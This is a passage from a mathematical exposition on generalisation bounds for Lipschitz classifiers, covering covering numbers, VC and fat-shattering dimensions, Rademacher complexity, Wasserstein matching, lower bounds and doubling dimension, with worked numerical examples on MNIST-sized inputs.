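The logarithm of the count grows exponentially with d, so the count itself grows doubly exponentially. The table shows this for L = D = 1 and r = 0.4, which is a crude accuracy for scores between −1 and 1. At this r, the upper bound uses balls of radius 0.1.

| d | Balls of radius 0.1 | Functions in the list, at least | Functions in the list, at most |
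|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 891 |
| 2 | 25 | 16 | 3.1 × 10^12 |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 10^308 | 10^(4.7 million) |
| 784 | 10^548 | 10^(3 × 10^235) | 10^(5 × 10^547) |

The bounds are far apart because the bases of their exponentials differ by a factor of up to 4. But a useful guarantee from this count requires log N(r) to be smaller than the number of examples, and even the lower bound rules that out at d = 784.

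The base-2 logarithm of N(r) is also the number of bits needed to specify a function in the class to within r. On the cube with d = 10, L = 1 and r = 0.1, the lower bound is 5^10 bits, equivalent to about 305,000 network parameters of 32 bits each. Lanthaler (2024), in *Operator Learning of Lipschitz Operators*, uses this count to reconcile two results on Lipschitz functions whose inputs are themselves functions. In the first, certain networks need a number of parameters exponential in 1/r. In the second, networks with more elaborate activation functions need a number that grows only as a power of 1/r. Lanthaler shows that the number of bits is exponential in 1/r for every activation function, so the second kind of network must store its fewer parameters with very high precision.

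### Labelling separated points arbitrarily

The number of inputs that a Lipschitz classifier can label in every possible way shows the same growth. As the previous section showed, a function with Lipschitz constant L can separate two classes with margin γ exactly when they are at least 2γ/L apart. Every labelling of a set of inputs is therefore possible with margin γ exactly when every pair of inputs is at least 2γ/L apart.

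A class shatters a set of inputs if it can produce every labelling of them. With γ/L = 0.1, the cube contains 6^d inputs at least 0.2 apart, and the class of Lipschitz classifiers shatters this set with margin γ. The set has 36 inputs for d = 2, about 60 million for d = 10 and about 10^610 for d = 784. The capacity of the class is therefore at least 6^d under Neyshabur and colleagues' rough definition, which is the largest number of examples on which the class can fit random labels.

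To see why this prevents learning, suppose that for d = 10 each new input is equally likely to be any of the 60 million points, and that each point's label was set by a coin flip. A learner with 6 million examples can fit all of them with margin γ. But it has seen at most a tenth of the points and can only guess on the rest, so its expected test error is at least 45%.

The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that a class can shatter. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, bound it for functions with L = 1 that answer +1 if f(x) ≥ γ, answer −1 if f(x) ≤ −γ, and abstain otherwise. Let V be the volume of the input space divided by the volume of a Euclidean ball of radius 1. Their result is

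(1/γ)^d · V ≤ VC dimension ≤ (3/γ)^d · V.

In their proof, the class shatters a set of points exactly when the open balls of radius γ around the points do not overlap, which is the condition derived above with L = 1. The bounds on the number of such balls come from a lemma in Szarek's *Metric Entropy of Homogeneous Spaces*.

To derive a lower bound directly, we add points at least 2γ apart until no more fit. Balls of radius 2γ around these points cover the space, so their total volume is at least that of the space. The number of points is therefore at least (1/(2γ))^d · V, which is smaller than the printed lower bound by a factor of 2^d.

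The printed lower bound is false, even for a disc of radius 1 in the plane, where V = 1. With γ = 0.01, the bound implies that the class can shatter at least 10,000 points. The discs of radius 0.01 around these points would not overlap and would all lie inside a disc of radius 1.01. Equal discs that do not overlap fill at most 90.7% of that larger disc, so at most 9,251 points fit. The same calculation rules out the printed bound for every γ below about 0.05. The error grows in higher dimensions because balls pack less tightly, filling only about 0.2% of the space in 24 dimensions.

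The upper bound also needs a condition on the input space. A line segment in the plane has zero area, so the printed bound would be zero, although the class can shatter points on the segment. A correct upper bound is the volume of the space enlarged by γ in every direction, divided by the volume of a ball of radius γ.

The growth is still exponential after these corrections. For MNIST-sized images under Euclidean distance, the corrected lower bound is about 10^43 points even with L = 1 and γ = 3 (more than a tenth of the diameter).

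Béthune and colleagues are more hopeful. Because their bound doesn't depend on the size of a network, they say that a network with L = 1 can be as large as we want without risking overfitting, provided that we choose the margin appropriately. But in high dimensions an appropriate margin may have to be a large part of the diameter. With a small margin, such a network can fit even random labels. They trained one on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes, after replacing the labels with random ones, and it reached 99.96% accuracy on the training data.

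### Measuring the average difference between functions

So far, we have measured the distance between two functions by their largest difference at any input, and in the coin-flip example we could choose any distribution of inputs. Bizeul and Klartag (2025) change both assumptions in *Entropy and Learning of Lipschitz Functions under Log-Concave Measures*. They measure distance by the root-mean-square difference, and they assume that the inputs have a log-concave distribution, whose density is e^(−V(x)) for a convex function V. The Gaussian distribution and the uniform distribution on a cube are examples.

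For a fixed accuracy r, they find that the logarithm of the number of functions then grows only as a power of d. The reason is easiest to see for a standard Gaussian, where a polynomial of degree q can approximate any function with L = 1 with a mean squared error of at most 1/(q + 1). For d = 784 and q = 2, such a polynomial has 308,505 coefficients and an error of at most 1/3. But the power of d depends on the accuracy. For an error of at most 0.01, this bound gives a degree of 99 and about 10^133 coefficients.

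Part of the improvement comes from the scale of the problem. Two typical inputs from a standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions are about 40 apart, but a score with L = 1 has a standard deviation of at most 1. Most of its values are close to its mean, so it is easy to approximate on average. The log-concavity assumption is also restrictive, because a log-concave density cannot have several separate peaks and so does not describe data in which each class forms its own cluster.

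### Requiring more smoothness

Requiring the functions to have several bounded derivatives also shrinks the class. With s bounded derivatives, log N(r) grows like (1/r)^(d/s). On a small cell of width h, a polynomial of degree s − 1 approximates such a function with an error of about h^s. Cells of width r^(1/s) therefore give an error of about r, and the cube contains about (1/r)^(d/s) of them. Lipschitz functions correspond to s = 1, where the polynomial on each cell is a constant.

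With r = 0.01 and constants left out, d = 10 requires 10^20 cells for s = 1, 10^10 for s = 2 and 100 for s = 10. For d = 784, ten derivatives still leave about 10^157 cells. The number of bounded derivatives must grow in proportion to the dimension to keep the exponent d/s fixed, so keeping it at 2 for d = 784 would require 392 of them.

Even this may not be enough, because the constants grow too. A proof in *Towards Empirical Process Theory for Vector-Valued Functions* (2022) uses a polynomial on each cell, with "s + d − 1 choose d" coefficients per cell. This is 92,378 for s = d = 10 and about 10^470 for s = d = 784.

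Novak and Woźniakowski proved that the problem remains even for infinitely differentiable functions. *Learning Functions of Few Arbitrary Linear Parameters in High Dimensions* (2010) gives their result for one class of such functions. To approximate every function in the class with an error below 1 at all inputs, a method needs the function's values at 2^(d/2) or more inputs, with d/2 rounded down. For d = 784 this is about 10^118. *Approximation of Functions* (2026) explains the proof technique, which uses functions that are linear in each variable separately and whose derivatives are never larger than the functions themselves. These functions are very smooth, but too many of them are independent for a method to tell them apart from a few values.

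*An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025) stresses that this limit applies to every approximation method, including deep networks, if all we know about the function is that it belongs to such a class. To avoid it, we would have to use a different class or know more about the structure of the problem, for instance that the inputs lie near a low-dimensional surface or that the function is a composition of simpler ones. *Approximation of Functions* likewise finds that structural assumptions often work better in high dimensions than the classical smoothness conditions. But it also cites a class of infinitely smooth functions for which Vybíral (2014) proved that the resources needed for approximation do not grow exponentially with d.

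### Common mistakes with these counts

The finite-class bound depends on the number of functions, and the logarithm of that number is itself of the order of the number of balls. With 5^784 balls, m = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is therefore vacuous. The easiest mistake is to use the number of balls as the number of functions. The logarithm is then only about 1,262, and the bound on the gap wrongly comes out at about 10 percentage points.

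A much smaller class, the distances ρ(p, ·) to a single point p, can be covered at radius t by B(t) functions, one for each ball, because moving p by t changes the function by at most t. Von Luxburg and Bousquet show that weighted sums of these distances, where the weights have absolute values adding up to at most 1, have the same Rademacher complexity as the single distances. Their bound for the sums therefore contains log B where the bound for all Lipschitz functions contains B. This is why the complexity of the sums falls faster as m grows, as mentioned in the previous section.

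A radius of 0.1 also means little unless we know the diameter of the space. If we store pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, covering the images with balls of radius 0.1 takes 1,275^d balls instead of 5^d. This does not make the classifier harder to learn, because the radius we need, r/(4L), also grows by a factor of 255. The range of the scores also differs between papers. Von Luxburg and Bousquet let |f| be as large as D when L = 1, Lanthaler limits it to 1, and *Efficient Regression in Metric Spaces via Approximate Lipschitz Extension* uses scores between 0 and 1. We have to rescale their formulas to the same convention before combining them.

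A Lipschitz constant and a covering number must refer to the same distance. Two MNIST-sized images (784 pixels) that differ by 0.1 at every pixel are 0.1 apart under the maximum distance but 2.8 apart under Euclidean distance. A function with L = 1 for Euclidean distance can therefore have L = 28 for the maximum distance. Raising this factor of 28 to the power 784 gives more than 10^1134.

A constant can also obscure the difference between the Euclidean and maximum distances. Von Luxburg and Bousquet write the covering number of the Euclidean cube as c/t^d, where c depends on d. This is fine for studying how the number changes with t while d stays fixed. But for d = 784, a volume argument shows that covering the cube takes at least 10^1437 Euclidean balls of radius t = 0.1, compared with 10^548 under the maximum distance, so c is at least 10^653.

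## From the count to an error bound and a sample size

Applied to the count of Lipschitz functions, the finite-class bound from the first section limits the gap to about √(log N(r)/(2m)) + 2r/γ. On a d-dimensional cube, log N(r) grows like (1/r)^d, so a smaller radius r reduces the second term but increases the first. Up to constants, the two terms are equal at r = m^(−1/(d+2)), and the bound shrinks at that rate as m grows. Von Luxburg and Bousquet improve the rate to m^(−1/d) by bounding the Rademacher complexity. One can show separately, by matching the points of two samples, that this complexity cannot shrink any faster when the inputs fill a cube with d ≥ 3.

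### The error bound

Let F be a class of score functions, and take the ramp loss with γ = 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

expected loss ≤ average loss on the training data + 2R(F) + √( 8 log(2/δ) / m ).

The loss here is the corrected one from the first section. It equals 1 whenever y·f(x) ≤ 0, so its expected value is an upper bound on the test error.

Von Luxburg and Bousquet name the proof's three steps but do not write them out. Replacing one training example changes the largest gap between expected and average loss over all f in F by at most 1/m. By McDiarmid's inequality, an extension of Hoeffding's, this largest gap is therefore rarely far from its expected value.

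The next step, symmetrisation, bounds that expected value. We replace the expected loss with the average loss on an imaginary second sample of m examples. Swapping the i-th examples of the two samples doesn't change their joint distribution, so we can attach a random sign to each difference of losses. This shows that the expected value is at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses. The last step, contraction, bounds the Rademacher complexity of the losses by that of the scores, because the ramp loss never changes by more than the score does.

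For m = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, the last term of the bound is 0.022. McDiarmid's inequality gives a smaller term, √(log(1/δ)/(2m)), or 0.005. The bound therefore depends almost entirely on R(F).

For a general margin γ, the ramp has slope 1/γ, so the complexity term becomes 2R(F)/γ. Let F₁ be the class of functions with Lipschitz constant at most 1 and |f| ≤ D. Multiplying these functions by L gives the class with constant L, so the term equals 2(L/γ)·R(F₁).

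### Combining covers at many radii

To estimate R(F₁), von Luxburg and Bousquet use a version of Dudley's entropy integral. They approximate each function in stages, first by a function from a short, coarse list, then by one from a list twice as fine, and so on. The correction from one stage to the next at radius u has size about u, so its average over m examples with random signs is typically about u/√m. The largest such average over all possible corrections is about u·√(log N(u))/√m. The long lists therefore affect only the small corrections, and summing over the stages gives an integral over u.

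For Lipschitz functions in two or more dimensions, this integral is infinite if it runs down to u = 0, because √(log N(u)) grows like u^(−d/2). Von Luxburg and Bousquet stop at a small scale ε:

R(F₁) ≤ 2ε + (4√2/√m) · ∫ √(log N(u)) du, with u running from ε/4 upwards.

The term 2ε accounts for the error from stopping early. If two functions differ by at most 2ε everywhere, their signed averages also differ by at most 2ε, for any choice of signs.

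Their next theorem inserts the count of functions, so the bound requires only the diameter and the number of balls that cover the inputs. For the cube [0,1]^d under the maximum distance, D = 1, and the sharper count from the previous section is close to (2/u)^d·log 3 for small u. With this value and d ≥ 3, the integral gives

R(F₁) ≤ 2ε + 1.48·ε·(8/ε)^(d/2) / ( (d/2 − 1)·√m ).

At ε = 8·m^(−1/d), the factor (8/ε)^(d/2) equals √m and cancels the √m below it. This leaves

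R(F₁) ≤ ( 16 + 23.7/(d − 2) ) · m^(−1/d).

Von Luxburg and Bousquet instead choose ε = m^(−1/d). For fixed d this gives the same rate, but it leaves a factor of 8^(d/2), about 10^354 for d = 784, in the second term. For d = 2 the integral gives a rate of log m/√m. For d = 1 the integral stays finite as its lower limit goes to zero, and the rate is 1/√m.

Since |f| ≤ 1 for every function in this class, R(F₁) cannot exceed 1. For d = 10, the formula gives a value below 1 only when m exceeds about 6 × 10^12.

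### Matching two samples

The constant in this bound comes from a chain of loose estimates, so the rate might also be too pessimistic. Von Luxburg and Bousquet check the rate with a second derivation.

Let x₁, …, xₘ and x′₁, …, x′ₘ be two independent samples of m inputs each, drawn from the same distribution. Each function in F₁ has an average score on each sample. The maximum discrepancy is the expected value of the largest difference between these two averages over all functions in F₁. It is at most 2R(F₁), so a large maximum discrepancy implies a large Rademacher complexity.

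We can pair each point of one sample with a point of the other. A function with L = 1 changes by at most ρ(x, x′) between the two points of a pair, so its average scores on the two samples differ by at most the average distance within pairs. This holds for every pairing, including the one with the smallest average distance. Some such function attains this smallest bound by Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, so the largest difference in average score equals the smallest average distance over all pairings.

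For example, suppose the two samples are {0.1, 0.9} and {0.4, 0.6} on the number line. The pairing with the smallest average distance joins 0.1 to 0.4 and 0.9 to 0.6, and that average is 0.3. The function f(x) = x has the same average, 0.5, on both samples. But f(x) = |x − 0.5| is 0.4 at both points of the first sample and 0.1 at both points of the second, so its averages differ by 0.3.

The smallest average distance over all pairings is the earth mover's distance from the second section, also called the Wasserstein or Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance. It equals the largest difference that a function with Lipschitz constant L = 1 can have between its averages over the two paired sets. This duality can also be derived using the Arens–Eells space.

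*On the Use of the Kantorovich-Rubinstein Distance for Dimensionality Reduction* (Giordano, 2023) applies the same duality to the two classes of a classification problem. If the distance between their distributions is large, some classifier with L = 1 separates them well. The maximum discrepancy measures how large a distance chance alone produces when both samples come from the same distribution.

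It is easy to see why this distance shrinks slowly. Each point must travel at least as far as the nearest point of the other sample. For uniformly distributed inputs on the cube under the maximum distance, the chance that any of m points lies within t of a given point is at most m·(2t)^d. It follows that the expected distance to the nearest one is at least

½ · d/(d + 1) · m^(−1/d).

This holds for every m, so the rate m^(−1/d) in the entropy bound is correct. For d = 10, the lower and upper bounds on R(F₁) differ by a factor of about 83.

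Von Luxburg and Bousquet rely on a sharper theorem by Dobrić and Yukich (1995), which shows that for Euclidean distance and d ≥ 3, the average matching distance multiplied by m^(1/d) approaches a limit as m grows. The limit is a constant depending on d times the integral of p(x)^(1 − 1/d), where p is the density of the inputs. If the inputs lie on a lower-dimensional surface, they have no density in the cube, so the limit is zero and the matching distance shrinks faster than m^(−1/d). Von Luxburg and Bousquet are therefore incorrect in stating that the limit is positive for arbitrary distributions on the cube. The uniform distribution has the largest limit of any distribution on the cube.

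In two dimensions, the matching distance for uniform points is of order √(log m/m), slightly smaller than the log m/√m from the entropy integral. Del Barrio lists upper and lower bounds of this order in *CLTs for transportation cost*, whereas von Luxburg and Bousquet quoted only the upper bound. *Asymptotics for Random Quadratic Transportation Costs* confirms that the ratio of the distance to its rate converges to a limit for every d ≥ 3, but describes the two-dimensional case as still open.

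### From the rate to a number of examples

Halving the guaranteed gap takes 2^d times as many examples at the rate m^(−1/d), and 4 times as many at the rate 1/√m, which holds for a single function and for many smaller classes.

| Rate | Value at m = 60,000 | Factor in m that halves it | m at which it equals 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| m^(−1/2) | 0.004 | 4 | 100 |
| m^(−1/3) | 0.026 | 8 | 1,000 |
| m^(−1/10) | 0.33 | 1,024 | 10^10 |
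| m^(−1/100) | 0.90 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 10^100 |
| m^(−1/784) | 0.986 | 10^236 | 10^784 |

The last row uses MNIST's dimension and number of training examples. Increasing the data a hundred thousand times, to 6 billion images, would only reduce 0.986 to 0.972.

These values leave out the constant, which depends on d and the choice of distance. The theorem of Dobrić and Yukich is also asymptotic, so on its own it does not bound the complexity at m = 60,000. The nearest-point argument does give a bound at this sample size. For uniformly random images in the 784-dimensional cube under Euclidean distance, the average matching distance is at least 6.7. Pairing the images without regard to distance gives an average of at most 11.4, even for a single pair. So 60,000 examples reduce the average distance by less than half.

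The complexity term 2(L/γ)·R(F₁) is at least L/γ times the matching distance. For these images, the term therefore exceeds 1 unless γ/L is greater than 6.7, about a quarter of the diameter of 28, however precisely R(F₁) is estimated.

Solving for m gives the number of examples that the bound requires. To bring the complexity term down to a gap g takes

m ≈ ( C · L·D / (γ·g) )^d,

where C depends on the distance and, mildly, on d. Take d = 10 under the maximum distance, with L·D/γ = 10 and g = 0.05. The upper bound on R(F₁) puts the required m at about 6 × 10^38. For uniformly distributed inputs the lower bound puts it at 4 × 10^19 or more, so even a perfect calculation of the complexity would leave a number that nobody can collect.

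### A loose bound or a rich class

A bound can be large simply because its proof is loose. The matching argument rules this out for the rate of the Rademacher complexity, but a proof that doesn't use Rademacher complexity might still give a better guarantee from the same quantities.

In an example with random images, a coin flip makes each of the 784 pixels black or white, and another coin flip labels each possible image. Two such images differ in about 392 pixels. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, the chance that some pair among 60,000 images differs in 256 pixels or fewer is below one in a billion, so all the training images are almost certainly more than 16 apart in Euclidean distance. A Lipschitz function can then give them any labels with γ/L = 8, so L·D/γ can be as small as 3.5 even when the labels are random.

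The ratio L·D/γ is close to its minimum of 2. The classifier has no training errors and every training example has the full margin, but its expected test error is 50%, because a new image is almost certainly not among the 60,000 training images. So any theorem that holds for all distributions and uses only m, d, L, D, δ and the training margins cannot guarantee an error much below 50% at m = 60,000, d = 784 and L·D/γ = 3.5.

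Noisy labels lead to the same conclusion. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2023) proves that a function fitting noisy data more closely than the noise level must have a Lipschitz constant of order m^(1/d) or more, however many parameters it has. In low dimensions, L has to rise as a learner fits more noise, so a large L is a useful warning sign. But for m = 60,000 and d = 784, m^(1/d) is only 1.014, so in high dimensions a function can fit noise and still have a small L.

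These results cover the whole class, which includes functions that fit random labels. They don't show that learning fails when the labels have a pattern, because they also cover functions that a particular learner would never choose on such data. Proving that every learner fails requires a different kind of theorem.

### Lower bounds for every learner

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) prove such a theorem in the nearest-neighbour chapter of *Understanding Machine Learning*. Let η(x) be the probability that an input x has the positive label, and suppose that η has Lipschitz constant c. For every learner and every sample size m up to (c + 1)^d/2, there is a distribution on the cube with noise-free labels on which the learner's expected error is at least 1/4. The printed statement omits "expected", and the proof works only when c is a whole number. The score 2η − 1 has Lipschitz constant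 2c and margin 1, so in the terms used here c is L/(2γ).

The proof places the inputs on a grid with c + 1 values per axis. Neighbouring grid points are 1/c apart, so every labelling of the grid satisfies the Lipschitz condition. The learner sees at most half of the points. For any unseen point, we can pair the labellings so that each pair differs only at that point. Both labellings in a pair produce the same training data, so the learner gives the same answer for both and is wrong for one of them. Averaged over all labellings, its error is 1/2 on the unseen points and at least 1/4 overall, so its error is at least 1/4 for some labelling.

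Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, an expected error of 1/4 also means that the error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

For d = 10 and L/γ = 10, the theorem rules out a universal learner with 30 million examples. For d = 784, the corners of the cube are enough for the argument, with c = 1, and the corresponding number of examples is 2^783, or about 5 × 10^235. Here L·D/γ is 56, because the diameter is 28 and neighbouring corners are only 1 apart. A counting argument from coding theory gives more than 10^44 corners that are all at least 14 apart, so learning still requires an infeasible number of examples even when a rule with L·D/γ = 4 labels every possible input correctly. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* shows more generally that, for a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with d, every learner needs a number of examples exponential in d on some distribution.

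The corresponding result for regression, where the labels are noisy numbers, is older. In *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression* (1982), Stone showed that, under regularity conditions, the average error in estimating an unknown function with s derivatives can shrink like m^(−s/(2s+d)), and that no method achieves a faster rate over the whole class. For s = 1, the case closest to Lipschitz functions, the rate is m^(−1/(d+2)).

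A simple method shows where the 2 in d + 2 comes from. It estimates the function at x by averaging the labels of points within a distance h. The function can vary by about h within that distance, and averaging about m·h^d labels leaves noise of about 1/√(m·h^d). The two are equal at h = m^(−1/(d+2)). Stone's formula gives smaller values for smoother functions. For d = 784 and m = 60,000, the value is 0.986 with one derivative, 0.87 with ten, and 0.06 with 392.

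Stone's theorem does not apply directly to classification, where only the sign of the score matters. If the scores are bounded away from zero, a rough estimate of the function can give the right labels.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David also prove a positive result, for the nearest-neighbour rule under the same condition on η and with Euclidean distance. Its expected error is at most

2 × (lowest possible error) + 4c·√d·m^(−1/(d+1)).

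The proof divides the cube into small boxes. If a new input lands in a box that contains a training example, its nearest neighbour is close and η is nearly the same at both points. The proof bounds the total probability of the boxes that contain no training example, and the number of boxes grows exponentially with d. The factor of 2 arises because the rule copies a single label, which may be noisy.

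For d = 10 and c = 5, reducing the second term to 0.05 takes about 10^34 examples. The lower bound rules out success only for samples of up to 30 million examples. The theorems don't determine whether learning can succeed with sample sizes between these two numbers, so they don't show that it needs 10^34 examples.

### What a hard distribution implies about real data

The lower bounds have the form "for every learner there is a distribution on which it fails". The distribution can depend on the learner, and another learner that guesses the right labelling in advance succeeds on it without any data. The distribution can also depend on the sample size m. If we instead fix one distribution with a Lipschitz η and let m grow, the limiting error of the nearest-neighbour rule is at most twice the lowest possible error.

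The hard distributions also differ from photographs and digits. They spread their probability evenly over at least 2m separate points, and the label of one point carries no information about the label of any other. Handwritten digits form clusters in which nearby images usually show the same digit. With 60,000 training images, the nearest-neighbour rule has an error of about 3% on MNIST, although its guarantee is vacuous by a wide margin.

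The lower bounds do rule out proving that 3% from the Lipschitz condition alone. A guarantee of small error based only on L, D, γ, d and m would also apply to the grid with arbitrary labels, where it is false. A useful guarantee needs either an assumption that the hard distributions violate or a measurement on the training data that would reveal them.

### Finite precision

All data on a computer have finite precision. The cube contains infinitely many points, but a computer can store only finitely many of them, and this changes the rate. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call the basic idea the "discretization trick" and apply it to parameters, as in the first section's count of networks with 32-bit parameters. The finite-class bound then applies, at the rate 1/√m.

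The trick works for inputs too. If only k different inputs are possible, there are at most 2^k ways to label them, and the finite-class bound limits the gap to

√( (k·log 2 + log(2/δ)) / (2m) ).

The dimension now enters the bound through k instead of the exponent of m. For images of 784 pixels with 256 grey levels, k = 256^784, or about 10^1888 possible inputs, so the constant in front of 1/√m is around 10^944. The bound stays vacuous until m is comparable to k.

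In *Tighter Learning Guarantees on Digital Computers via Concentration of Measure*, Kratsios, Neuman and Pammer (2024) aim to tighten the finite-class bound, which ignores the distances between inputs. They account for these distances through the Wasserstein distance between the sample and the true distribution. To bound it, they map the k possible examples into a space of a chosen dimension j, where the rate at which the sample converges to the true distribution is known. A small j gives a fast rate, but fitting many points into few dimensions distorts their distances, which increases the constant in the bound.

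The result is a family of bounds that all hold at once, so we can use whichever is smallest for the given m. With factors that do not depend on k, j or m left out, they are:

| Dimension j | Bound on the distance |
|---|---|
| 1 | k · m^(−1/2) |
| from 3 to about 8 log k | √(log k / j) · k^(2/j) · m^(−1/j) |
| above that, but below d | log k · m^(−1/j) |
| d | m^(−1/d) |

With k = 1,000 possible examples in 784 dimensions and m = 60,000, the formula gives 4.1 for j = 1 and 0.37 for j = 56. At m = 100 million the order is reversed, with 0.10 for j = 1 and 0.32 for j = 56. The omitted factors could shift the crossing point, but in general slow rates with small constants are better for moderate m, and the 1/√m rate is better when m is very large.

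For image-sized inputs, it is hard to accept Kratsios and colleagues' suggestion that the limits of digital computing may help explain why machine learning succeeds in practice despite pessimistic theory. With k = 10^1888, 8 log k is about 35,000, far above d = 784, and the best bound in the table for any realistic m is again m^(−1/784).

The lower bounds lead to the same conclusion without any hidden constants. The hard distribution on the corners of the cube consists of black-and-white images, each of which a computer can store exactly in 784 bits. Rounding the inputs therefore leaves this distribution unchanged, and a universal learner still needs more than 10^235 examples. Finite precision would help at realistic sample sizes only if the inputs that actually occur were a tiny fraction of those a computer can represent.

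## Using the dimension of the data instead of the dimension of the input

The bounds so far depend on the inputs only through their diameter and B(t), the number of balls of radius t that cover them. These balls covered the whole cube, including inputs that never occur as data, such as images of pure static. Two score functions that agree wherever data can occur have the same test error, so the balls only need to cover that region.

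### The doubling dimension of a curve

MNIST-sized images in which all 784 pixels have the same grey level form a straight line from the black image to the white one, with a Euclidean length of 28. Covering this line takes 140 balls of radius 0.1, compared with at least 10^1437 for the cube.

The doubling dimension is the base-2 logarithm of the number of half-radius balls needed to cover any ball in the space. On the line, a ball is an interval, and two intervals of half the length cover it, so the doubling dimension is 1. For the whole d-dimensional cube under the maximum distance, each axis takes two intervals, so covering a ball takes 2^d smaller balls and the doubling dimension is d.

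A curve can have a doubling dimension above 1 if it winds through many directions. Suppose we start with a black image and turn its pixels white one at a time, passing gradually through grey. A single number describes each image on this curve, the number of pixels changed so far. But each pixel moves the image along a new axis, so after n pixels the Euclidean distance from the start is only √n. A ball of radius 4 around an image on this curve reaches 16 pixels in each direction, while a ball of radius 2 reaches 4. Covering the larger ball therefore takes four smaller ones, so the doubling dimension is at least 2.

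A Lipschitz classifier with γ/L = 3 can give any labels to a set of images that are at least 6 apart. The straight line has room for 5 such images, the winding curve for 22, and the cube for at least about 10^43.

### From the doubling dimension to an error bound

Gottlieb and colleagues bound the size of such a set in any metric space. Write dim for the doubling dimension. A ball of radius D contains the whole space, 2^dim balls of radius D/2 cover it, and after j halvings we have 2^(j·dim) balls of radius D/2^j. Once this radius is below γ/L, no ball can contain two points that are 2γ/L apart. This happens as soon as 2^j exceeds L·D/γ. Apart from rounding, a Lipschitz classifier can therefore label at most

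(L·D/γ)^dim

points in every possible way with margin γ.

The rounding matters because j has to be a whole number, so 2^j can be as large as 2L·D/γ. Suppose a space has three hubs with three satellites each. Each satellite is at distance ½ from its own hub, and all other distances are 1. Four balls of half the radius are enough to cover any ball, so dim = 2. With 2γ/L = 1, the printed bound is 2² = 4, but all nine satellites are at distance 1 from one another. Replacing L·D/γ with 2L·D/γ corrects the bound, which is then 16 in this example.

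A standard theorem turns this count into an error bound. Let V be the fat-shattering dimension at margin γ/16, which for Lipschitz functions is the largest number of points that the class can label in every way with that margin. If a function in the class gives all m training examples a margin of at least γ, then with probability at least 1 − δ

test error ≤ (2/m) · ( V·log₂(34em/V)·log₂(578m) + log₂(4/δ) ),

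where e ≈ 2.718. The smaller margin multiplies L·D/γ by 16, so V is at most (16L·D/γ)^dim before the correction for rounding. If some training examples miss the margin, their share adds to the bound, and the other term shrinks like 1/√m instead of 1/m, up to logarithms.

V does not depend on m, so the dimension no longer appears in the exponent of m. The ramp loss changes with every small change in a score, so estimating its average more precisely requires finer covers. Here, two functions count as different only if their scores differ by a fixed fraction of γ. The bound also applies to the nearest-neighbour rule. When the two classes are well separated, the rule's error falls roughly as 1/m once m passes a critical number, much faster than the m^(−1/(dim+1)) rate in the classical analysis.

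But the critical number is of the order of V, which grows exponentially with dim. For the line of grey images with L·D/γ = 10, a direct count gives V = 81. The bound is then 1.09 for 60,000 examples, which is vacuous even though the data has only one dimension. For a million examples, it is 0.095. For dim = 13, the formula (16L·D/γ)^dim gives about 4.5 × 10^28.

The doubling dimension is also defined for data without coordinates. Gottlieb and colleagues prove that the space of n-point sets in the unit square, under the earth mover's distance, has doubling dimension at most of order n·log n. This bound is already large for sets of 20 points.

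### Cells in which the loss barely changes

Counting functions is not the only way to use a cover. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, look only at the function that the learner returns. Before seeing the data, we divide all possible labelled examples into K cells. The learning algorithm is (K, ε)-robust if the loss of a new example differs by at most ε from the loss of any training example in the same cell. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss and the average training loss then differ by at most

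ε + M·√( (2K·log 2 + 2·log(1/δ)) / m ),

where M is the largest possible loss.

To see why, suppose that every cell contained exactly its expected share of the training examples. A new example has the same loss, up to ε, as the training examples in its cell, so the gap would be at most ε. The square root accounts for the difference between the actual and expected shares. The K cells can form 2^K unions, and the finite-class argument from the first section bounds the error in the share of every union at once. The logarithm of 2^K is K·log 2, so this error is at most of order √(K/m).

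For Lipschitz functions, K is again a covering number. We cover the inputs with balls of radius γ/(2L), remove the overlaps, and split each cell by label. Two inputs in the same cell are at most γ/L apart. If a training example in the cell has margin γ, the score cannot change sign within the cell, so the classifier is either right on every example in the cell or wrong on all of them. This gives ε = 0 and K = 2·B(γ/(2L)). The bound also includes a term for the fraction of training examples with smaller margins.

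The table applies this to a cube under the maximum distance with L·D/γ = 10, m = 60,000 and δ = 0.05. Covering the cube takes ten balls along each axis, so K = 2·10^dim.

| Dimension of the cube | Cells K | Guaranteed gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 200 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 22 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 68 |
| 5 | 200,000 | 215 |

This bound is useful in dimension 1, although the previous bound was vacuous for the same L·D/γ. By dimension 5, this bound is vacuous too. With the ramp loss instead of the error count, ε grows in proportion to the radius, and the best radius gives a rate of m^(−1/(dim+2)), the same as the finite-class bound.

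Xu and Mannor also prove that an algorithm generalises if and only if it satisfies a weaker form of robustness, which only requires that, for nearly all test samples, the average loss is not much larger than the training loss. This condition is so close to the definition of generalising that it gives no new way to check whether an algorithm generalises. The bound with K cells is more useful, and Neyshabur and colleagues also draw on it.

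### Counting only the occupied cells

To use a cover of the data region, we have to know where the data lie. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, avoid this. They divide the whole input space into K cells and let T be the number of cells that contain at least one training example. For losses between 0 and 1, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

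expected loss ≤ training loss + ε + (1 + √2)·√( T·log(2K/δ) / m ) + 2T·log(2K/δ) / m.

The difficult part of the proof is bounding the total probability of the empty cells, because there can be an enormous number of them. The proof does this without adding up their probabilities one by one. All the training examples lie in occupied cells, so the total probability of the occupied cells can't be far below 1, and the total probability of the empty cells must therefore be small. K enters only through a union bound over the cells, which introduces a log K.

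The theoretical gain is large for data near a low-dimensional set. Dividing a d-dimensional cube into cells of width w gives K = (1/w)^d cells, so log K is only proportional to d. The exponential growth is now in T, which depends on the dimension of the data. In one example, p coordinates vary freely and the others hardly vary, and T grows exponentially with p instead of d. If the probabilities of the cells, sorted from largest to smallest, fall exponentially, T grows only like a power of log m.

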